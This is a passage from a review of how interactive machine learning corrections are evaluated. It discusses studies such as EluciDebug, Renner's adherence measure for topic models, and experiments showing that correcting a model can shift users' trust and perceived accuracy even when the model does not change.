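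Finally, the user can predict the model's answers on new photographs, before and after the corrections. If the filter agrees with the birdwatcher 80% of the time, a birdwatcher who knows nothing about the filter can predict 80% of its answers by giving their own. That 80% is the baseline, and only a higher score shows some understanding of where the filter goes wrong. This is easier to see on a test where the filter gets half the answers wrong, because the same strategy then scores only 50%.

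### What the usual measures leave out

| Measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on public labels | Whether this user would have given those labels |
| Overlap between attribution map and marked region | Whether the answer still depends on the wrong part |
| Success with simulated users | What happens when people slip, tire or change their minds |
| Rating straight after use | Whether the user still agrees after acting on the answer |

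Public labels are convenient because nobody has to collect new ones, and most people would agree with them on a task like telling hockey from baseball. They are a poor substitute for a user's own labels when the task depends on differences between users. A filter could match a public collection of "restful" photographs perfectly and still reject this birdwatcher's photographs of sleeping flocks.

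The map measure has already failed in practice. One of the corrections that Friedrich and colleagues tested on the skin lesions nearly cleared the patches from the map without improving accuracy. Simulated users help compare algorithms over thousands of sessions, but a result that depends on perfect answers needs a trial with people before anyone relies on it.

### EluciDebug: better models and better understanding

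Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested both the model and its users' understanding of it. Their 77 participants, who had little or no programming experience, spent 30 minutes teaching EluciDebug, the email sorter with adjustable word weights, to separate messages about hockey from those about baseball. EluciDebug started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Of the participants, 37 could only label messages, while the other 40 could also see the reasons for each prediction and add, remove or reweight words.

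| Average per person | Labels only | Explanations and word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Word changes | – | 61 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

During the session, the labels-only group's classifiers used the ten most informative words, and the second group's used whatever short list the user had made. The second group built better classifiers with fewer actions. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the labels-only group, which had labelled more messages, had the better classifiers. Each action by the second group still improved its classifiers more, and the labels-only group never led after equal numbers of actions. Changing words therefore suits a user with little time or few examples,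 while someone who can label 182 messages in half an hour may do better to label them.

To measure understanding, the researchers showed participants three short messages about swimming and tennis, said that a classifier had learned from only these, and asked how it would sort twelve new ones and why. A grader who didn't know which version each participant had used scored only the reasons, since a guess between two topics is right half the time. Most of the difference between the groups came from words with no obvious link to a topic, where the second group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the first 2.8. The number of messages in each folder also affected the classifier's answer, but more than half of each group got none of the questions about this right.

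During the test, though, the second group also saw a display of important words like the one in EluciDebug, so part of their lead may come from reading the display rather than remembering how the classifier worked.

Participants who understood more also tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation across all 77 was weak (0.28). It doesn't show that understanding caused the better corrections, because the second group had both better tools and higher understanding scores, which could produce such a correlation by itself. Correlations within each group would be more convincing.

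The study also does not show that the classifiers moved towards their users' own preferences, because everyone had the same goal and the right answer for each message was the newsgroup it came from.

### Football tactics from narrated demonstrations

*Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what each user meant. Twenty experienced soccer players used a mixed-reality headset to teach a virtual coach a tactic, such as luring a defender away from a teammate. Each player acted out the tactic twice while explaining it. A model that processes images and text turned the recordings into a program, which the system displayed as a flow chart and then acted out with its own narration. The player could correct the flow chart once and the system's performance once.

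The study scored each program before and after the corrections. *Correctness* was the player's rating of the performance against a fixed list of requirements. For *completeness*, the player drew the flow chart they had intended:

completeness = (intended steps and arrows that the program contains) / (all intended steps and arrows)

If the player draws six steps and six arrows and the program has nine of the twelve, completeness is 75%. Steps that the player never wanted don't lower the score, so a cluttered program can score 100%. Five players complained that complex flow charts were hard to read, often because they had redundant parts.

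Completeness rose by an average of 16.68 percentage points (p = 0.03) and correctness by 6.87 (p = 0.10). Both p-values come from one-sided tests for improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06 for completeness. The completeness average covers only 12 of the 20 players. Kim and colleagues left out one player whose program was already perfect, but that doesn't explain the other seven missing players. If all eight had no change, the average gain across the 20 players would be about 10 points.

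The players also drew their intended flow charts after seeing both versions of the program, and may have borrowed from the newer one. Drawing the chart before the first demonstration would have prevented this. The researchers did control for changing criteria by asking players to stick to their original tactic even if they thought of a better one.

Seven of the 20 improved on neither measure. In four cases the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the player couldn't tell what to correct because the system didn't show which condition it was. Two players wanted curved runs and knew these were missing, but couldn't fix the program because the system had no command for them. Two lost parts of their program because the repair step no longer had the original demonstrations. One of them ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the system cut the program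 short.

### Did the model do what the user asked?

A correction may fail because the user asked for the wrong thing or because the system didn't carry out the request. Accuracy mixes these together. Renner (2020), in *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, separated them by measuring adherence, the degree to which an update does what the user asked, and instability, the amount that it changes elsewhere. (Renner also led the email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues.)

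The study used topic models, which sort documents into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Each topic appears as a ranked list of words, and the user can add a word, move it up the list, merge two topics and so on. For moving a word,

adherence = places the word actually moved / places the user asked for

If a user drags "luggage" from eighth place to second and it ends up fourth, it has moved four of the six places requested, so adherence is 4/6, or 0.67. If the word moves the wrong way, adherence is negative. Instability is the average share of the top 20 words that disappear from topics the user didn't touch. If each of the other nine topics loses two words, instability is 0.10.

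Renner studied 95 people who organised 9,178 complaints to airlines for an imaginary travel blog. Each person used one of three methods for updating the model. Two of the methods encoded a request as a change to the model's starting assumptions, and the third encoded it as a constraint on which words could go in which topic.

| | Assumptions, random sampling | Constraints, random sampling | Assumptions, direct calculation |
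|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence, all requests | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Adherence, moving a word | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Adherence, creating a topic | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Instability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| "The tool made the changes I asked it to make" (out of 7) | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

Participants noticed when a word did not move, but not when the constraint method put only about half of their chosen words into a new topic. They rated all three methods about equally for creating a new topic. Renner suggests that people find it hard to tell a perfect new topic from one that is good enough. A system should therefore measure adherence itself instead of relying on users to report failures.

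High adherence doesn't prove that the model has improved, because a system can carry out a bad request perfectly. Although 98% of participants thought their final model was better, only 42% had raised its coherence, a score based on how often a topic's words appear together in Wikipedia. Coherence is also not a good measure of intent, because it weights every topic equally, while someone writing about lost luggage may care about just one. If participants had sorted a sample of complaints by hand before they started, Renner could have compared the final topics with what each person wanted.

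Designers disagree about how closely a model should adhere to user feedback. Teso and colleagues list "always honoring feedback" among the principles of good design, since people may stop correcting a system that ignores them. EluciDebug does this by rescaling the user's word weights as labels accumulate, so that the weights never lose their influence. As the previous section discussed, there are also reasons to let data gradually outweigh a mistaken correction. Under either policy, the system should follow Renner's suggestion and explain why the model can't carry out a request, for instance because a word appears in none of the documents. Users should also be able to lock topics they are happy with.

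### Following users for days and weeks

The sessions in these three studies lasted about an hour or less, which is too short to show whether a correction still suits the user a week later. Several newer studies follow people for longer, but none carries out the whole test described above.

Wang and colleagues had people build and revise comment filters for three weeks with a tool called Puffin. Every other day, participants marked mistakes among the comments the filters had caught. They could therefore find comments that were wrongly caught, but not ones that were wrongly let through. A fair check would also include a random sample of the comments the filters let through.

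*Compass* (2026) describes a tool for adjusting social media feeds. It compares eight people who used the tool with seven who did not, over 62 sessions, by counting how many of the videos they watched matched what they had asked to see more of or to avoid. This measures the feed against each person's stated wishes, but a classifier judged the matches, using a less precise threshold than the tool's. Asking participants to label a sample of the videos would show how many of the matches were correct.

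People may also judge the same answer differently later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension called BITE with eight people for two weeks. The extension prompted them for ratings right after a chatbot conversation, and again when their browsing or email suggested they had acted on the advice, for example by booking a trip. The participants had 182 conversations and gave second ratings for 71. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward, often after people had checked other sources.

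The result for trust was only just significant (p = 0.045). BITE collected six ratings, and if the researchers tested all six, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would reach that level by chance alone. The model never changed, so the study is about the ratings used to judge a model rather than the effect of corrections. Still, it gives a reason to repeat blind ratings after the user has acted on the outputs.

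Repeated ratings have their own problem, which is that people change simply by using a system. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some used a model personalised from earlier conversations or a survey, and others used an unpersonalised one. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use, whichever model people had.

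A before-and-after test of corrections needs a comparison group that uses the same model for the same length of time. Ideally, this group would also give corrections, but the system would save them without applying them until the study ended. Both groups would then have the same practice at correcting the model, so any extra gain in the group whose corrections were applied during the study would come from changes to the model.

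## What users come to believe about a model they have corrected

When a study collects corrections without applying them, the model stays the same, so the study can show how making corrections affects users' opinions of it. Several experiments of this kind have found that opinions can rise or fall, so a user's feeling that a model has improved is poor evidence that it has.

Even an unbiased user has little evidence of whether the corrections worked. Suppose the birdwatcher judges the "restful" filter by looking at 20 photographs before the corrections and 20 others after. If the corrections did nothing and the filter still agrees with the birdwatcher on 72% of photographs, the second batch will contain fewer mistakes than the first about 43% of the time, by chance. If the corrections raised agreement to 80%, the second batch will still contain at least as many mistakes as the first about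 34% of the time.

### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to review boxes drawn around faces in photographs. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand, but participants believed a face detector had produced them. They saw three rounds of 30 photographs and estimated the detector's accuracy after each round.

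About half of the participants corrected every mistake by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. They believed the detector learned from this, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds for a simulated update. The others only marked the detector's result on each photograph as right or wrong, and expected their answers to go to the researchers. Participants' responses had no effect on the detector's accuracy, which rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Every participant saw 18 mistakes in 90 photographs.

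People who corrected the detector's boxes trusted it less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether its accuracy rose or fell. The researchers had expected people to trust the detector more if it improved after their feedback. The effects were modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust and 4% of the variation in the accuracy estimates.

Participants noticed real changes in accuracy. At the end, those who had seen it rise rated the change in the detector most positively, and those who had seen it fall rated it lowest. But a rise from 70% to 90% cuts the mistakes from nine per round to three, and the restful filter's gain of eight points would be much harder to see. Trust did not follow the real changes, and people who watched the detector get worse were not significantly less convinced that it had used their corrections properly.

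Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. If checking a photograph takes four seconds and fixing its boxes takes eight more, then in a round of 30 photographs with six mistakes, someone who only marks right or wrong spends 20% of their time on the mistakes, while someone who fixes them spends 43%. The explanation is plausible, but the people who fixed boxes also expected the detector to learn and had to wait for it, and either could have lowered their opinion of it.

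### A text classifier that seemed to improve

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (July 2026) reports three more experiments by the same researchers. This time accuracy was always 80%, and the models did not learn.

The first experiment used the face detector again and tested the effect of drawing boxes separately from the effect of expecting an update. Two of its four groups came from the 2020 study. Expecting an update made no significant difference, although people who had been promised one only mildly agreed that the system used their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7).

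The other two experiments used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had influenced it most. The researchers had built in some faults, such as counting "hardware" as a sign of history. One group reviewed the results without expecting the classifier to change. A second corrected the topic and rated the five words. A third did the same and could also replace and reorder the words.

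| Experiment | People | Perceived accuracy over three rounds | Effect of more detailed feedback on perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 107 | Fell | Borderline |
| Text, same order for everyone | 144 | Rose | Not significant |
| Text, varied order | 94 | Rose | Not significant |

The third experiment varied the order of the passages, because the later passages in the second experiment might have made the classifier look better. The change between rounds then accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's estimates, compared with 17% in the second experiment, so the order may explain part of the original rise. But the participants also differed, with students in the third experiment and paid online workers in the second.

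The abstract overstates the results for faces. It says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which is what the researchers found in 2020. In the new analysis, drawing boxes had no significant effect on trust. The researchers also call the effect on perceived accuracy not significant, reporting p = 0.050, though their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057. On the final question, people who had drawn boxes were more likely to think the detector had got worse. This was the clearest difference, but it only just reached significance.

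### Fixing mistakes or shaping the system

The researchers attribute the different results to how the two kinds of feedback feel. A face is either in the picture or not, so correcting a box feels like repairing a faulty machine. Which five words are most important is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them feels like bringing the system closer to one's own thinking.

The experiments give little support to the idea that people think a model is more accurate because they feel they have shaped it. Perceived accuracy rose even among people who gave the text classifier no feedback and did not expect it to learn, so that feeling can't explain the rise in their group.

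The text experiments also test this fairly directly. Correcting a topic has a right answer, while choosing the key words does not, so the group that chose words should have thought better of the classifier. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. The test is imperfect because the people who corrected topics also gave some subjective feedback by rating the words.

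The face and text experiments are harder still to compare. The tasks differed in medium (pictures or passages) and in the number of items per round (30 or 15), and only the text classifier explained its answers. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity by itself and that the explanations may have mattered. They also suggest that participants gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning. This fits the results better, since everyone in the text experiments saw the words that influenced the classifier, but the effect would then be due to the explanations rather than the feedback.

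A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same photographs and the same unchanging filter. Half the participants would correct the filter on whether each photograph contains a bird, and the other half on whether it is restful. Until someone runs this experiment, we can safely conclude only that people's estimates can rise or fall even when the model doesn't change, and that nobody can yet predict the direction from the kind of correction.

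### Forecasts that people can adjust

Other research has found that giving people control over a model makes them view it more favourably. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' rankings, from 0 to 100, on a maths test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 places on average.

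Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to take its forecasts as they were, but 76% did when they could move each forecast by up to 10 places. In a second study of 816 people, 71% chose the model when the limit was 10 places, 71% when it was five and 68% when it was two, so the size of the limit hardly mattered. When they could change nothing, 47% chose the model.

These adjustments are temporary corrections, but bonuses still rose because people's own forecasts were worse than the model's. In a third study, people who relied on themselves were off by 24.5 places, those who used the model unchanged by 18.2, and those who adjusted it by up to 10 places by 17.9. As a rough estimate, combining these errors with the choices in the first study, average error would fall from about 22.5 places to 19.5, almost entirely because more people used the model.

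In the first round of the third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to accept the model's ten forecasts, adjust them within limits or change them freely. Those who had to accept the forecasts were the least satisfied, but their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people who could change them freely.

People who had been able to adjust the model also thought more highly of it afterwards, relative to their own ability, than people who had been forced to accept its forecasts. For the next round, 30% of the first group chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of the second, although the model was the same for everyone. Part of this difference may come from feedback about their own forecasting, since people who had only accepted the model's forecasts never found out how badly they would have done alone.

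The effect on people's choices has held up fairly well. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 people predicting bicycle rentals and again found that people were more willing to use a model they could adjust. Showing them how the model worked had no significant effect. Adjustments weren't always harmful, since 68 people predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

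Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) let people influence how the model was trained, which is closer to a lasting correction. People were more willing to use the model when they could choose its learning algorithm, but not when they could choose its input factors. The study only partly replicated the original effect.

### Controls that do nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, users often blamed themselves, even if the settings had random effects.

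*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect from a larger study. In it, 762 American adults had a minute to browse a Twitter feed. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, some a sham slider that shuffled the posts, and others no slider. The largest average gap between any two groups was about 0.13 points, whereas the original study had found a gain in satisfaction of about one point on a 7-point scale.

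Only around 30% of people with a slider used it. Those who did, including users of the sham version, were probably slightly more satisfied, but they had chosen to use it and may have differed from non-users in other ways. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the 2018 study partly because it showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a sham slider helped people by giving them something new to read. In Hsu and colleagues' own feed, everyone could scroll to more posts.

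Research on choice in general also suggests that people don't easily mistake having a choice for having control over the outcome. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Being able to choose, for example between lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

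### Which findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible, because the researchers asked different questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How accurate is it? | People who corrected faces gave lower estimates in 2020; the 2026 result was borderline |
| Has it changed? | People noticed changes of 20 points, but also saw changes when there were none |
| Would you use it? | More people said yes when they could adjust its forecasts |
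| Are you satisfied? | Adjustable forecasts raised satisfaction; a feed slider did so clearly in one study and barely in another |

Users' satisfaction with a model doesn't measure its accuracy. A birdwatcher could believe that the filter is right 70% of the time when it is right 80% of the time, and still be glad to use it because they can overrule it. Pathologists using SMILY trusted it more than a conventional search, although their diagnoses were not detectably better. Satisfaction still matters, because people abandon tools they dislike and, as the email experiments showed, get frustrated when they can see a weak model's reasons but can't respond to them.

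The two feed studies do conflict, because they measured the same thing with similar sliders. The later one deserves more weight because it was larger and addressed other explanations more closely.

Correcting the face detector lowered people's opinion of it, but adjusting the forecasts raised their opinion of the forecasting model. Participants had to fix every mistake the face detector made, and each one was obvious. With the forecasts, they could adjust as little as they liked, didn't learn the results until the end of the round, and compared the model with their own ability at a difficult task. Any of these differences could explain why the effect reversed.

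Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that telling people that algorithms can learn makes them more willing to take algorithms' advice. The promise of an update did not similarly improve users' opinions of the face detector, but they had watched it make six mistakes in every round, before and after each supposed update.

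### What to show after a correction

Users can't reliably sense whether a model has improved, so the system should tell them and show what changed, including on items they never touched. *User Ex Machina* (2021) reports that simulated edits to topic models often made the models worse in ways a user would find hard to judge. The system in *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues, 2023) lets people record each step and compare the results. A similar system could show a birdwatcher every photograph whose label had changed since the last correction.

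The system should also show what did not change, such as requests it couldn't carry out and mistakes that remain. Otherwise users may blame themselves, as they did with the random feed controls, or assume that the model has no remaining problems. The system also needs to report separately how closely it followed users' requests and how accurate the model is. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of updating topic models and found that the methods that followed users' requests more closely produced worse topics.

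For the restful filter, the report at the end of a session might read: "The filter now matches your judgment on 80 of 100 test photographs, up from 72. It fixed nine mistakes, made one new one, and still gets 19 other photographs wrong. Two of your corrections had no effect." This shows the birdwatcher both the measured result and the failures that a single score would leave out. During the session, messages like this should use the development set.

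Users also need to see ordinary successes. Someone who spends an hour fixing a filter's mistakes has mostly seen its errors, and a random sample of its answers would give a fairer picture. Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest alerting users when they have spent a disproportionate share of their time on a system's weaknesses. They did not test whether such an alert would improve users' estimates of the system's accuracy. Their set-up would suit that test well, because they know the detector's real accuracy in every round.
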